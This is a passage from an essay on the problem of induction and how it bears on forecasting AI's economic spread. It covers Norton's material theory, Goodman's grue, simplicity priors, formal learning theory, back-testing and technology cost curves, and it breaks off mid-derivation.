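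Mill asked why a single instance is sometimes enough to establish a general conclusion, while "myriads of concurring instances" sometimes barely support one. He wrote that whoever could answer this "has solved the problem of induction". Forecasters should care about his question because they have so few cases. Depending on the answer, four general-purpose technologies might be enough to support a conclusion about AI, or even four hundred might be too few.

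### Bismuth and wax

Norton answers Mill by comparing two inductions. The first is that some samples of bismuth, a metal, melt at 271°C, so all samples do. The second is that some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples do. They have the same form, but chemists accept the first after a few measurements, and nobody should accept the second even after melting ten thousand candles.

The difference is that bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" names many different mixtures of hydrocarbons. In Norton's material theory of induction, every good induction depends on a fact like the one about elements, which we can call its warranting fact. Such facts hold only in limited domains, so no rule of induction works everywhere. A chemist who generalizes from one sample of an element still takes a small risk, because some elements,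 such as sulfur, come in several forms with different melting points.

A warranting fact also determines which properties carry over. Norton (2021), in *A Material Defense of Inductive Inference*, gives the example of Marie Curie, who isolated a tenth of a gram of radium chloride and inferred from it what all radium chloride crystals look like. The sample was also in Paris, but she did not infer that all radium chloride is in Paris. Earlier chemists had found that each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic crystal form, so one sample was enough to establish the form. No similar fact links a substance to a city, so even a million samples from Paris would not have justified a conclusion about where all radium chloride is.

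Norton's argument against universal rules starts from the fact that the conclusion of an induction goes beyond its premises, so there is always some possible situation in which the induction would fail. For example, residents of a town that has had snow every winter might expect snow next winter. This is reasonable if the climate is stable, but not if it is warming quickly. The residents could add a rule about when to trust past winters, but that rule would also fail in some situations, so relying on it would assume another fact.

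Norton concludes that facts alone justify an inductive inference. Someone could object that a rule might contribute too, as a recipe does along with its ingredients. A forecaster doesn't have to settle this, because either way no rule will carry a pattern over to AI without a fact about AI.

The snow example also shows the difference between a false prediction and a poorly supported one. Residents of a place with a stable climate have good reason to expect snow in a given winter, even though it occasionally doesn't come. If the climate is warming, the same prediction is poorly supported, even if it happens to snow. So if AI does spread slowly, that alone won't show that the people who predicted it had good reason to.

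### What comes after 1, 3, 5, 7?

Most people continue the series 1, 3, 5, 7 with 9, but the next number is 11 if these are the odd primes with 1 included, and 2 if they are the first decimals of 359/2,645, which is 0.13572… Norton thinks nobody can infer anything without information about where the numbers came from. The next number is 9 if they are the right-hand page numbers of a book, but if they are balls from a lottery machine, every remaining ball is equally likely to come next.

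The same series appears in Galileo's work on falling bodies. In successive equal intervals of time, a body falls distances in the ratio 1 to 3 to 5 to 7. Galileo had no accurate clock and had to choose his interval arbitrarily, but he held that the ratios would be the same for any interval. This is a strong restriction. To double the interval, we add the distances in pairs:

1 + 3, 5 + 7, 9 + 11 = 4, 12, 20 = 4 × (1, 3, 5).

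The odd numbers pass this test. The primes fail it, because their pairs add up to 4, 12 and 24, which is 4 × (1, 3, 6). Norton reports a proof that a law passes for every choice of interval only if the distance fallen in interval number *t* is proportional to

*t*ᵖ − (*t* − 1)ᵖ

for some positive number *p*. The second distance is three times the first, so 2ᵖ − 1 = 3 and *p* must be 2. The formula then becomes 2*t* − 1, which gives the odd numbers.

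Galileo didn't have the mathematics to prove this in general, but two distances and one fact about intervals are enough to determine the entire series, which four numbers alone can't do. In the same way, one well-supported fact about why firms were slow to use electricity could help a forecaster more than the histories of another dozen technologies.

### Norton on grue

The symmetry between "green" and "grue" seems to threaten this theory too, because any reason to prefer green would become a reason to prefer grue if we swapped the words. Norton (2006), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New*, replies that this symmetry holds only when we ignore everything else we know. In practice, we can distinguish the two hypotheses using other facts, such as those about minerals and light that Warren cited.

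A defender of grue could restore the symmetry by rewriting all of science in grue-like terms. Norton answers that we would then have no reason to think the rewritten science described a different world. Similarly, two observers moving past each other at a constant speed can describe the laws of physics in exactly the same sentences, and physicists conclude that neither observer is the one who is really at rest. Someone who insists that ordinary science and its grue version disagree has to appeal to a difference that nobody can state.

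Forecasters never face the total version of Goodman's problem, because two people who disagree about AI still agree about nearly everything else, including how factories, wages and computers work. They can look among those shared facts for one that favours one pattern over the other. Goodman's defenders may feel that the total version remains, since an emerald dug up in 2031 will look green or blue whatever words people use.

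Norton also doubts that "green" is a good predicate for beryl, which jewellers call emerald only when impurities have coloured it green. A thousand green emeralds are therefore no reason to expect the next piece of beryl to be green. Lists of general-purpose technologies have a similar defect when economists compile them in hindsight.

### Do warranting facts need support of their own?

Chemists know that elements are uniform because they have tested many of them, which is itself an induction. By Norton's theory, this induction needs a warranting fact, and that fact needs another. Several critics think this regress brings Hume's problem back. Thomas Kelly imagines a person about to make their first induction. They know only the particular things they have observed, and a warranting fact would have to be more general than those, so they could never begin. John Worrall objects that the chain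 has to include a first generalization. Gerhard Schurz thinks the facts would have to become more and more general, which leads back towards the uniformity of nature.

In 2003, Norton replied that tracing these reasons is an ordinary part of science, and that the chain might end in plain facts of experience. Worrall and Kelly found this inadequate. Norton gives a better answer in a later chapter, also called *The Problem of Induction*. He says people can assume a warranting fact provisionally, but must then look for evidence for it and give up the induction if they find none. On this view, facts from different subjects support one another and don't have to form a ladder of increasing generality.

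Norton's example is the conservation of energy. In a lecture in the winter of 1862–63, the physicist Hermann Helmholtz went through falling weights, springs, steam engines, chemical reactions and electric currents. In each case, when the capacity to do work disappeared in one form, it appeared in another. Separate experiments supported each of these results, and the results together supported the general law. Such a network contains circles of support, but Norton considers a circle harmful only if it produces a contradiction or leaves it open which conclusion to draw.

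Like Boyd's similar defence, this wouldn't satisfy a sceptic, but it does give forecasters a standard. A forecaster who assumes that AI will require firms to reorganize, as electricity did, still has to find evidence for that assumption. Physicists had decades to collect the evidence about energy, but someone who must decide this year whether to close a training college may have to act without such evidence, and should at least know that it is missing.

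In *What Are the Drivers of Induction?*, Reiss (2019) makes a different objection, that scientists often rely on assumptions that aren't facts. Chemists made good inductions with the early theory of crystals, even though it wrongly allowed each substance only one form. Social scientists assume that people are rational, knowing that this isn't quite true.

Statisticians also often assume that their cases are independent. Reiss repeats an example from the statistician David Freedman, in which probation officers cite people for breaking the rules in 17 of 100 contacts. If the contacts are independent, the standard error of the estimated rate of 17% is about 4 percentage points. If officers who have just cited someone are more likely to cite the next person, the standard error is about 6 points. Past technologies aren't independent, since computers needed electricity, so twelve of them may provide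 less evidence than twelve independent cases would.

Reiss seems right about this. A forecaster can use a slightly false assumption if it is close enough to the truth for the purpose. How close it must be depends partly on how much harm an error would do. A person choosing an evening course can rely on a rougher assumption than a government deciding whether to cut unemployment insurance.

### Write down the fact, the evidence and whether it holds for AI

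Norton recommends moving the risk of an induction from the rule to the fact. Nobody can say how reliable "the past will continue" is in general, but people can investigate a claim about elements or factories. For a forecast about AI, this means writing down three things:

1. the fact that made the pattern hold for past technologies
2. the evidence for that fact, apart from the pattern itself
3. whether the fact holds for AI, and how anyone knows

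The falling cost of manufactured goods is a good test case. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. The costs of solar panels and many other products have fallen in a similar way. At that rate, if the thousandth unit costs $100, the two-thousandth costs $80 and the four-thousandth $64. Suppose a forecaster predicts that the cost of an answer from an AI model will likewise fall by 20% each time the total number of answers doubles.

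The usual explanation of Wright's curve is that people who repeat a task find quicker ways to do it. Workers in many trades get faster with practice, which is some evidence for this apart from the curve. In American shipyards during the Second World War, though, practice probably mattered less than the smooth curve suggests. The hours needed for each Liberty ship fell steeply as a yard built more of them, but the economist Peter Thompson later found that new equipment explained a large part of that fall.

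Learning by repetition plausibly holds for the factories that make AI chips, where engineers run the same steps many times and track down faults. It hardly holds for the answers AI produces, since producing one isn't practice that makes the next one cheaper. Answers have become cheaper largely because engineers found better algorithms and designed better chips, and that progress could continue without many more answers or stall despite them. The forecaster might instead propose that more customers bring in more money for research. That could well be true, but the forecaster would then need evidence about how much research lowers the cost, which Wright's aeroplanes don't provide.

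The same fact can help choose between two curves that fit the record equally well. If production of some chip has doubled every two years, we can't tell from its price history whether the cost falls by 20% per doubling or by 20% every two years. Suppose production then starts to double every six months. Over the next two years, the cost will fall by 59% if it depends on production, but by only 20% if it depends on time. Someone with good evidence that practice lowers the cost has a reason to prefer the 59%. (How well such curves have predicted costs is a separate question, which people can test on old data.)

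### Laws and trends

A fact may be true of AI now but no longer true by the date of the forecast. The philosopher Karl Popper discussed this danger in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a criticism of thinkers who hoped to predict the course of history. He distinguished laws, which apply whenever their conditions are met, from trends, such as the growth of the world's population, which occur over a particular stretch of history. He pointed out that a trend can last for hundreds of years and then change within a decade.

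Popper thought that a person could explain a trend by the conditions that produce it, and expect it to continue while those conditions last. He thought it was a mistake to forget the conditions and treat the trend as a law, and he blamed this mistake on a failure to imagine the conditions changing. Popper rejected induction altogether, but people who accept it can still use his distinction between trends and laws.

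Despite its name, Moore's law is a trend, and so is the slow spread of past general-purpose technologies. "Technologies spread slowly when firms must rebuild their factories around them and people must do the rebuilding" is closer to a law, because it includes its conditions. We can use it to forecast AI only after checking whether those conditions hold for AI.

### When people change their behaviour

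Some conditions change because people respond to a policy. The economist Robert Lucas made this point in 1976 about the statistical models that governments used to choose policies. For years after the Second World War, unemployment in many countries tended to be lower when inflation was higher, so it looked as if a government could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. But the pattern depended partly on workers and firms not expecting the inflation. When they came to expect it, they built it into wages and prices, and in the 1970s many countries had high inflation and high unemployment at the same time.

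Lucas made the general argument that people's decisions depend on what they expect a government to do, so a new policy can change those decisions and any pattern that results from them. One of his examples was a tax credit for investment. If a government offered firms a permanent credit for buying AI, a forecaster might estimate their response from how much firms bought under earlier credits. But if those credits were temporary, firms would have hurried to buy before the credits expired. A permanent credit gives them no reason to hurry, so a forecast based on the old figures would probably overestimate the immediate response.

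Economists have often tried to answer this criticism by building models on things that policy doesn't change, mainly people's preferences and what technology lets them do. This approach is hard to apply to AI because AI changes what technology lets people do.

Lucas's argument shows that a pattern may break when policy changes, but not that it will, or by how much. The melting point of bismuth doesn't depend on what anyone expects, and some habits barely depend on it either. A forecaster who relies on past hiring or investment should ask whether the people involved expected something then that they wouldn't expect now.

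### Will control make the future harder to predict?

Ćirković and Walker (2021) argue in *Induction Ain't What It Used to Be* that induction will become less useful everywhere. Their technology premise is that intelligent beings will affect, or be able to affect, more and more of the universe. Their behaviour premise is that whatever these beings can affect is less predictable than what they can't. If both premises are true, our ability to predict the universe will decline.

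Their main example is Halley's Comet. In 1945, astronomers could predict that it would next pass closest to the sun in 1986, and they can now predict that it will do so again on 28 July 2061. Although astronomers' instruments and theories have improved since 1945, Ćirković and Walker think we should be less confident about 2061 than people in 1945 should have been about 1986, because by 2061 many countries and companies may be able to push the comet off course. More generally, they think our universe is becoming less like a pack of cards dealt repeatedly in the same order and more like one reshuffled after every deal.

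They accept that their own argument is a prediction, but say it is a very vague one. Vague predictions can stay reliable when precise ones fail. One of the two once promised a class a hundred correct predictions of coin flips, and kept the promise by predicting "heads or tails" every time.

The technology premise seems true if civilization survives, since people already move rivers and change the climate. But the premise is only about what people will "be able to affect", and the forecast also depends on how likely they are to interfere. If the chance that anyone will move the comet is one in a million, the forecast for 2061 is almost as good as if nobody could.

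The premise also adds little to a forecast about jobs or factories, because people controlled those in 1800 too. Mill owners decided to buy power looms just as firms now decide to buy AI. AI would change this mainly if the systems took over decisions from people. Ćirković and Walker suggest that if beings far more intelligent than humans controlled the world, we would understand it about as well as apes understand the human world. That is a stronger reason for doubt than the comet, but it applies only to forecasts that extend to a time when such beings exist.

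For the behaviour premise, they rely on the better record of the natural sciences and on the example of climate. Projections of warming by 2100 run from about 2°C to 6°C above 1990 levels. They report that much more of this spread comes from different assumptions about society than from different models of the physics. This is good evidence that human decisions can be hard to predict, but it doesn't show that control generally makes outcomes less regular.

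Control often makes a pattern more reliable. A thermostat keeps a room near 20°C in January and in May, while the temperature outside varies. Reiss gives the example of gold coins. Weighing one coin normally tells us little about the others, because mints make coins of many sizes. But if a single government controlled all minting and reliably produced only one kind, its control would be the warranting fact that let us weigh one coin and know the weight of all of them.

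Ćirković and Walker mention that most predictions in physics are about experiments that physicists designed to keep out disturbances. So some of the natural sciences' success, which was supposed to support the behaviour premise, comes from control. They also concede that social scientists would predict well if a political party took over and banned all innovation, though they think this extremely unlikely. But less drastic measures, such as standard screw threads and railway timetables, also make many small parts of life more predictable.

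Control can make something more or less predictable, depending on who has it and what they want. One person with a thermostat and a settled preference keeps a room at a steady temperature, but two people who disagree and keep changing the setting may make the temperature less predictable than it would be with no heating. Competing AI companies may be more like the two people, while a regulator that must approve every medical use of AI could make the adoption of AI in hospitals quite predictable.

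That kind of regularity can also end suddenly. If the government in Reiss's example decided to mint a heavier coin, anyone who inferred the weight of new coins from old ones would immediately be wrong, however many old coins they had weighed. A forecaster who relies on a pattern that a company or government maintains therefore needs to find out why it maintains the pattern and what would lead it to stop.

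## See how far formal rules can decide

Finding out why each company or government maintains a pattern takes a lot of work. It would be much easier to apply a rule that chose which pattern to project from the record of past technologies alone, without any other knowledge of the subject. Goodman showed that such a rule can't rely only on the form of an argument. But it might measure something about the competing patterns themselves, such as how simple they are, or how often a person who adopted one might have to change their mind.

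### Measuring simplicity by length

Computer scientists measure the simplicity of a hypothesis by its description length. This is the length in bits, *K*, of the shortest program that produces the hypothesis's predictions, written in a chosen programming language. A forecaster can give each hypothesis a starting weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so that every extra bit halves the weight. With a suitable convention for where programs end, the weights add up to no more than 1, and the forecaster can treat them as prior probabilities.

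Suppose "all emeralds are green" takes 100 bits to write as a program. "Emeralds are green up to number 700,000 and blue after that" takes about 120, because the program also has to store the number. The prior odds are then 2²⁰ to one, or about a million to one, in favour of green. Both hypotheses fit the first 700,000 emeralds equally well, so observing them doesn't change the odds, and the forecaster projects green without knowing anything about minerals.

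This prior has some odd consequences. For example, a switch to blue after emerald 1,048,576 is easier to describe than a switch after most other numbers of similar size, because 1,048,576 is 2 to the power 20. The forecaster therefore has to consider that switch more probable, although no fact about emeralds makes powers of two special.

A more serious problem is that description length depends on the language. If "grue" and "bleen" were the basic words, the grue hypothesis would be the short one. The invariance theorem limits how much this can matter. For any two programming languages *P* and *Q* that can express every computation, there is a constant *c* such that

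|*K*ₚ − *K*_Q| ≤ *c*

for every hypothesis.

The proof uses an interpreter, a program in *Q* that runs programs written in *P*. Putting it in front of the shortest *P* program for a hypothesis gives a *Q* program that makes the same predictions. This program is longer only by the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every hypothesis. An interpreter written in *P* that runs *Q* programs works the same way, and *c* is the length of the longer interpreter.

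A constant sounds harmless, but here it is an exponent. A change of language can multiply or divide the weight of a single hypothesis by up to 2ᶜ. It can change the odds between two hypotheses by up to 2²ᶜ, if one gets *c* bits longer and the other gets *c* bits shorter. In this example, *c* is 20:

| | Length if "green" is basic | Length if "grue" is basic |
|---|---|---|
| All emeralds are green | 100 bits | 120 bits |
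| All emeralds are grue | 120 bits | 100 bits |
| Prior odds, green to grue | about 1,000,000 to 1 | about 1 to 1,000,000 |

Enough evidence can outweigh a difference like this, as long as the hypotheses disagree about the cases observed. In the invented example about jobs, each case on which the plain pattern and the new-tasks rival disagreed could change the odds by a factor of 3. A thousand such cases would change them by a factor of about 2¹⁵⁸⁵, so a difference of 20 bits would hardly matter.

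Twelve such cases would change the odds by a factor of only 531,441. If all twelve favoured the rival, a forecaster who began with odds of a million to one for the plain pattern would still consider that pattern about twice as probable as the rival. A forecaster whose language reversed the prior odds would favour the rival by more than 500 billion to one. The twelve past technologies in that example don't change the odds at all, so the choice of language alone determines the answer.

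A theorem in *Law without law* (2017), a paper on the foundations of physics, raises the same problem. The paper applies the theorem to a regularity in what an observer sees and to a grue-like version that reverses after a very large number of observations. Before the reversal, the observer has seen nothing that separates the two, and the theorem covers both. The paper answers that the theorem holds only once the number of observations is large enough. This removes the contradiction but doesn't help an observer who has to bet on the next observation.

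### Aaronson on small and large problems

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in 2011 that grue matters less as a learning problem gets larger. He separates how fast descriptions grow with the problem from the extra length that comes from the choice of words. Someone who has no word for "green" might need descriptions ten times as long. If their language allows definitions, they can define "green" once and use the word from then on, which adds only a fixed length. In both cases, the change of vocabulary doesn't turn slow growth into explosive growth.

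Languages that differ in expressive power are an exception. If one language lets statements nest only two deep and another allows any depth, some descriptions may be exponentially longer in the first. But a language with "green" and a language with "grue" don't differ in this way, since people can define each word using the other.

Aaronson doesn't think this solves the riddle. He accepts that vocabulary could affect a prediction about emeralds. The remaining puzzle is why "green" suits the world better than "grue", and he thinks this is more about the world than about language. His distinction does explain why people who fit models to millions of examples seldom worry about grue. Forecasts about AI have far fewer examples to draw on, perhaps a dozen past technologies, and one new case to predict.

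Aaronson also discusses a theorem from 1984 by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, which relies on the number of hypotheses rather than their length. Suppose a forecaster considers *N* hypotheses, one of which is true, and the cases are independent random draws. Take

*m* = (1/ε) ln(*N*/δ)

cases. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis that fits all of them will be wrong about no more than a fraction ε of new cases. For 1,000 hypotheses, an error rate of 10% and a 5% risk of failure, *m* is about 99. With twelve cases, the same formula guarantees only an error rate of 83% or less, which is nearly worthless.

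Counting hypotheses improves on description length because the count doesn't depend on what the hypotheses are called. Valiant's result belongs to statistical learning theory. *Testability and Ockham's Razor* (2009) compares one of that theory's central ideas to Karl Popper's degrees of testability. A forecaster who allows enough hypotheses can fit any record, so finding one that fits doesn't test it.

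More technologies wouldn't remove the main difficulty, which is that the theorem requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the old ones. Aaronson considers this its most serious drawback. The theorem applies to a student who prepares for an exam with last year's questions, but not to a physicist who predicts something unlike anything people have observed. The forecasters' basic disagreement is about whether AI comes from the same distribution as looms and tractors.

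### Simplicity limited by what people can measure

Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, tries to define simplicity in a way that doesn't depend on language. He begins with a trick more extreme than grue. For any theory, however complicated, we can invent a symbol Ξ for a quantity that is zero exactly when all of the theory's laws hold, and then write the whole theory as "Ξ = 0". Since this works for every theory, length can't measure simplicity unless something limits which symbols people may use.

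Scorzato's limit comes from measurement. Every model must list the quantities assumed to be directly measurable and how precisely people can measure them. A single direct measurement must give a central value inside a convex range, which includes everything between any two of its points. For example, one thermometer reading can mean 20 ± 1°C, but not "either 20 ± 1°C or 30 ± 1°C".

Grue fails this test. Suppose someone measures the colour of a newly found emerald very close to time *t*, and their clock is slightly imprecise. In terms of colour and time, the measurement is one small box around "green" and *t*. In terms of grue and bleen, the box splits in two, because the stone is grue if they saw it just before *t* and bleen if they saw it just after. People can still find out whether most stones are grue, but only indirectly.

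On Scorzato's account, two versions of a model are equivalent only if they are logically equivalent and allow the same measurements with the same precision. A model's complexity is the length of its shortest equivalent version in any language. "Ξ = 0" generally doesn't count as a version of the original theory, because nobody can measure Ξ directly. Scientists, he says, reject a model if another is at least as simple and accurate, and clearly better on one of the two.

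He applies this to history as well as physics. According to a German joke, the city of Bielefeld doesn't exist, and everyone who claims to have been there is part of a conspiracy or a victim of it. No evidence can refute this, but it requires an extra assumption, for example that people who say they lived in Bielefeld always lie. A believer could hide the assumption by defining "Ξ-people" as everyone except those who say they lived there. "Ξ-people rarely lie" is then as short as "people rarely lie". But to replace "people" with "Ξ-people" everywhere, the believer would need to know whether each person in every survey had claimed to have lived in Bielefeld, and surveys don't record that.

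In principle, this definition mostly escapes the dependence on language, because it uses the shortest version of a model in any language. Scorzato also answers the objection that someone could build a grue detector. Such a detector would either be less precise near *t* or need new physical laws and an additional measurable quantity, which would make the model longer. The definition still depends on what people can measure directly, but this is much less arbitrary than depending on language, because it is harder to invent an instrument than a word.

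In practice, nobody can check every possible version of a model to find the shortest, so Scorzato accepts that scientists estimate complexity from the way they already write their theories. This may be good enough to reject grue, but economists have no instrument that directly measures "general-purpose technology" or "enough new work". They construct these categories from prices, hours and surveys, so forecasters could reasonably disagree about which pattern is simpler.

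The new-tasks rival fits past technologies as well as the plain pattern does but has an extra condition, so we should reject it if we judge the two on their own. But Scorzato also argues that a model gains simplicity by sharing assumptions with other models that we need anyway. Economists already need the assumption that employers give work to whoever does it better or more cheaply. With it, the new-tasks rival adds very little, and the plain pattern may be the one that needs an extra assumption. Which of the two is simpler therefore depends on how much of the economy the forecaster is trying to describe.

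Even a clear result wouldn't show that the simpler pattern is likely to continue. Like Goodman, Scorzato aims only to describe which predictions people accept, and he thinks that anyone who demands more has gone back to Hume's problem.

### Counting changes of mind

Formal learning theorists compare rules for forming conjectures by whether someone following each rule would eventually reach the truth, and how often they might have to change their mind first. They avoid both simplicity priors and lists of natural words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) traces the approach to work by Hilary Putnam and Mark Gold in the 1960s.

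Suppose that someone examines emeralds one at a time without end, and that one of these hypotheses is true:

- All of the emeralds are green.
- The emeralds are green before number *t* and blue from number *t* onwards, where *t* can be 1, 2, 3 or any later number.

A rule is reliable if a person who follows it will eventually settle on the true hypothesis, whichever one that is. They may never be certain that they have reached it.

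Wesley Salmon objected that reliability alone is a weak requirement. A person could predict a million times in a row that the next emerald will be blue, and only then switch to "all green". If all emeralds are green, this person still ends up with the truth. Learning theorists therefore also look for rules that minimize the maximum number of changes of mind. Moving from "no opinion" to a conjecture doesn't count as a change.

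The natural rule is to conjecture "all green" until a blue emerald appears, and then to conjecture that the rest will be blue. A person who follows this rule changes their mind at most once. If all the emeralds are green, they never change it. If the first blue emerald is number *t*, they change it then, and their new conjecture must be right, because only one hypothesis on the list has its first blue emerald at *t*.

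A person with a different reliable rule might see some green emeralds and conjecture that blue will begin at some later *t*. If emerald *t* is green, this conjecture is false. If the emeralds after it are also green, the person must eventually switch to "all green", because otherwise they would never reach the truth in a world where all emeralds are green. They have then changed their mind at least once. But the next emerald could be blue, since the list includes a hypothesis for every possible *t*, and they would then have to change their mind again.

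For example, suppose one person follows the natural rule, another starts by conjecturing that emeralds are blue from number 3 on, and the first blue emerald is number 5.

| Emerald | Colour | Conjecture under the natural rule | Conjecture under the other rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | green | all green | blue from 3 |
| 2 | green | all green | blue from 3 |
| 3 | green | all green | all green (first change) |
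| 4 | green | all green | all green |
| 5 | blue | blue from 5 (first change) | blue from 5 (second change) |

After any run of green emeralds, a person who wants to be sure of changing their mind at most once must either conjecture "all green" or have no opinion. In *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference*, Schulte (2005) explains that this requirement doesn't settle when to conjecture, so a cautious person could wait for a thousand emeralds first. Waiting becomes a mistake if they also want to reach the truth quickly. In *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry*, Schulte (2001) proves with the philosopher Kevin Kelly that only the natural rule then meets both aims, because every other rule either risks a second change of mind or loses time for no gain.

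This argument doesn't depend on whether "green" or "grue" is the basic word. People who spoke of grue and bleen would describe the emeralds differently but count the same number of changes. The two kinds of hypothesis differ in what evidence could show. Someone who sees the first blue emerald knows which hypothesis is true and never has to abandon it, while no number of green emeralds can prove that all emeralds are green.

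### Which alternatives are on the list?

Schulte presents this as a solution to Goodman's riddle. Impressively, he gets a preference for green without assuming that grue is unnatural or improbable. But the result depends on the list of hypotheses. The table gives the best conjectures for someone who has seen only green emeralds and isn't willing to wait.

| What could be true | Conjectures that risk the fewest changes |
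|---|---|
| All green, or blue from one known number | Either one |
| All green, or blue from any number up to a known last one | All green, or blue from the last possible number |
| All green, or blue from any number at all | All green |
| All green, or several colour changes, with more of them possible the later the first one comes | None, because no rule has a fixed limit on changes |

In the top two rows, a person willing to wait can avoid changing their mind. They give no opinion until the last possible number, and then they know the answer.

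The philosopher David Chart found a list for which the best conjecture is grue. He used patterns that go from green to blue and later return to green for good. Here is a simple list, written for technologies, that has the same effect:

- All technologies spread slowly.
- Technologies spread slowly until AI, and then AI and everything after it spread quickly.
- Technologies spread slowly until AI, then quickly for a while, and then slowly again, starting from some later technology.

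Someone who begins with "always slow" might have to change their mind twice, first if AI spreads quickly and again if a later technology spreads slowly. Someone who begins with "slow until AI, then quick" has to change their mind at most once. If AI spreads slowly, they switch to "always slow". If AI spreads quickly but a later technology spreads slowly, they switch to the third kind of pattern. So by Schulte's standard, a forecaster should predict that AI will spread quickly, although every technology so far has spread slowly.

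Schulte, in *What To Believe and What To Take Seriously*, accepts that Chart's construction is correct. He replies that his own theory selects a hypothesis from a given list, and that deciding which hypotheses to put on the list is a different problem. This is a fair defence of the theorem. But forecasters who disagree about AI often disagree about which exceptions to take seriously, so for them the theorem leaves much of Goodman's riddle unsolved.

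The preference for green also depends on which changes of mind count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a refinement by Konstantin Genin and Kelly, who count only changes from a true hypothesis to a false one. If a person sees only green emeralds and conjectures one grue hypothesis after another, none of the changes count because each replaces one false belief with another. If this person never gives up "all green" after adopting it, they do as well as someone who followed the natural rule. The other changes may still be worth counting, because revising a theory is expensive. Thomas Kuhn pointed out that scientists have to retrain and buy new equipment, and a company that keeps revising its forecasts may have to do the same.

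### What the result supports for technologies

If every technology so far has spread slowly, and the first exception could come at any time, Schulte's result supports projecting "slow" until a technology spreads quickly. Someone who instead predicted that the railway would be the exception, then the telephone, then the computer, would have had to keep changing their mind.

Someone asking only whether AI will be the exception has a different list, with one possible break. That is the top row of the table, where "always slow" and "slow until AI" do equally well, and a person who can wait should have no opinion. A defender of the slow-diffusion claim therefore can't use the result against a critic who has a specific reason to single out AI.

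The pattern must also have no exceptions, which is rare in the history of technology. The encyclopedia gives an example in which either all but a finite number of swans are white or all but a finite number are black. A person who kept the first hypothesis until the evidence contradicted it would keep it forever, because every black swan could be one more exception. A reliable alternative is to switch whenever more than 70% of the swans seen so far are the other colour. If "technologies spread slowly" allows exceptions such as smartphones, a forecaster needs a similar rule, and a single fast technology such as AI might not be enough to justify switching.

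Even for an unbroken pattern, the result doesn't establish how likely AI is to be the exception. The natural rule leads to the same conjecture whether that probability is 1% or 90%. It guarantees that a person who follows it will change their mind at most once, and AI might be the reason they have to.

Learning theorists also count changes of mind without weighing the damage done by each mistaken belief. An engineer who believes a dam will hold, and stops believing it only when the dam bursts, changes their mind once. Suppose that strengthening the dam would cost $1 million and prevent a burst that would cost $200 million. The town should pay for the work if the probability of a burst is above 0.5%, even if "the dam will hold" is the right conjecture by Schulte's standard. A government deciding whether to fund retraining before it knows how AI will affect jobs has to make a similar comparison,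 which requires a probability.

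## Test the projection on earlier cases

A forecaster can get such a probability from the forecasting rule's record. In a back-test, the forecaster applies the rule to past cases, using only the data available at the time, and scores the results. Hanson wanted people to rely on concepts that had already proved useful ("test near, apply far"). A back-test can show whether a rule would have proved useful, even if nobody used it then.

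### How to run a back-test

Someone who wants to know whether past technologies can predict how fast AI will spread could proceed like this:

1. Write down the category, the outcome, the measure and the method of scoring before looking at any results.
2. Put the past technologies in order of date and hide all but the first few.
3. Forecast the next technology from the ones before it, reveal what happened, and move on to the one after that.
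4. Do the same with at least one rival rule, and compare the scores.

The order of the cases matters because nobody can use technologies that come after AI to forecast it. A rule that uses smartphones to "predict" electricity has an advantage it won't have in a new case.

Suppose, as an invented example, that we know how many years each of five technologies took to reach half of the firms that could use it. One rule predicts that the next technology will take the average of all the earlier times, another that it will take as long as the latest one, and a third that the time will change by the same amount as it last did.

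| Technology | Actual years | Average of earlier ones | Repeat the latest | Repeat the latest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | | | |
| 2 | 35 | | | |
| 3 | 30 | 37.5 | 35 | 30 |
| 4 | 20 | 35 | 30 | 25 |
| 5 | 10 | 31.3 | 20 | 10 |
| Average error | | 14.6 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| Forecast for the sixth | | 27 | 10 | 0 |

Predicting from the average did worst in the back-test and overestimated the time in every case. That rule gives 27 years for the sixth technology. The back-test is useful because the rule looked reasonable until someone compared it with a rival.

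The rule with the best score predicts that the sixth technology will take zero time to reach half of all firms. That is impossible, although nothing in the rule's record counts against it. Three forecasts are too few to establish a rule, and even a long record can't show that the next case resembles the earlier ones. A back-test can eliminate bad rules, but forecasters still have to ask why a successful rule worked.

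### Why the measure comes first

Yudkowsky complained that if people choose the measure afterwards, they can always find one that gives a straight line. For example, processor clock speeds stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing. Someone who predicted steady growth in "computing power" could have claimed success by deciding later that this meant transistors.

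The complaint also has a mathematical version. Any series that keeps rising can be made perfectly steady by defining a new measure. For the series 3, 4, 11, 50, the measure would turn 3 into 1, 4 into 2, 11 into 3 and 50 into 4. But this definition doesn't cover numbers above 50, so its inventor can extend it to suit any forecast.

The scoring method can also affect the result. Suppose a forecaster predicts 20 years for a technology that took 10, and 50 years for one that took 40. Both forecasts are 10 years too long, but the first is double the true figure and the second is only a quarter too high. It may be reasonable to measure error either in years or as a proportion of the true figure, but a forecaster who chooses between them after seeing the results can make a favourite rule look better.

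### Technology cost curves

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues back-tested cost forecasts for 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium, beer and solar panels. They collected yearly cost and production figures covering between 10 and 39 years. For each technology, they fitted a rule to the data up to some past year and used it to forecast the later costs. They scored each forecast by the logarithm of its ratio to the true cost, so that predicting three times the true cost is as bad as predicting a third of it.

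They compared six rules. Moore's law, in its general form, predicts that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law predicts that it falls by a constant percentage each time total production doubles. A rule from the engineer C. Goddard predicts cost from annual production, because large factories can often make each unit more cheaply. The other three were a delayed version of Wright's law and two combinations of these ideas.

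Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that combined the two fitted the earlier data well, but its forecasts were so bad that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Its extra flexibility had let it fit chance patterns in the earlier data, a problem that checking only how well each rule fitted the past would have missed.

The laws of Moore and Wright nearly tied for the same reason that the chip's price history couldn't separate time from production. The economist Devendra Sahal had suggested this explanation in 1979. Suppose cost falls and total production grows at constant rates:

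cost = *B*e^(−*mt*) and production = *A*e^(*gt*).

Solving the production formula for *t* and putting the result into the cost formula gives

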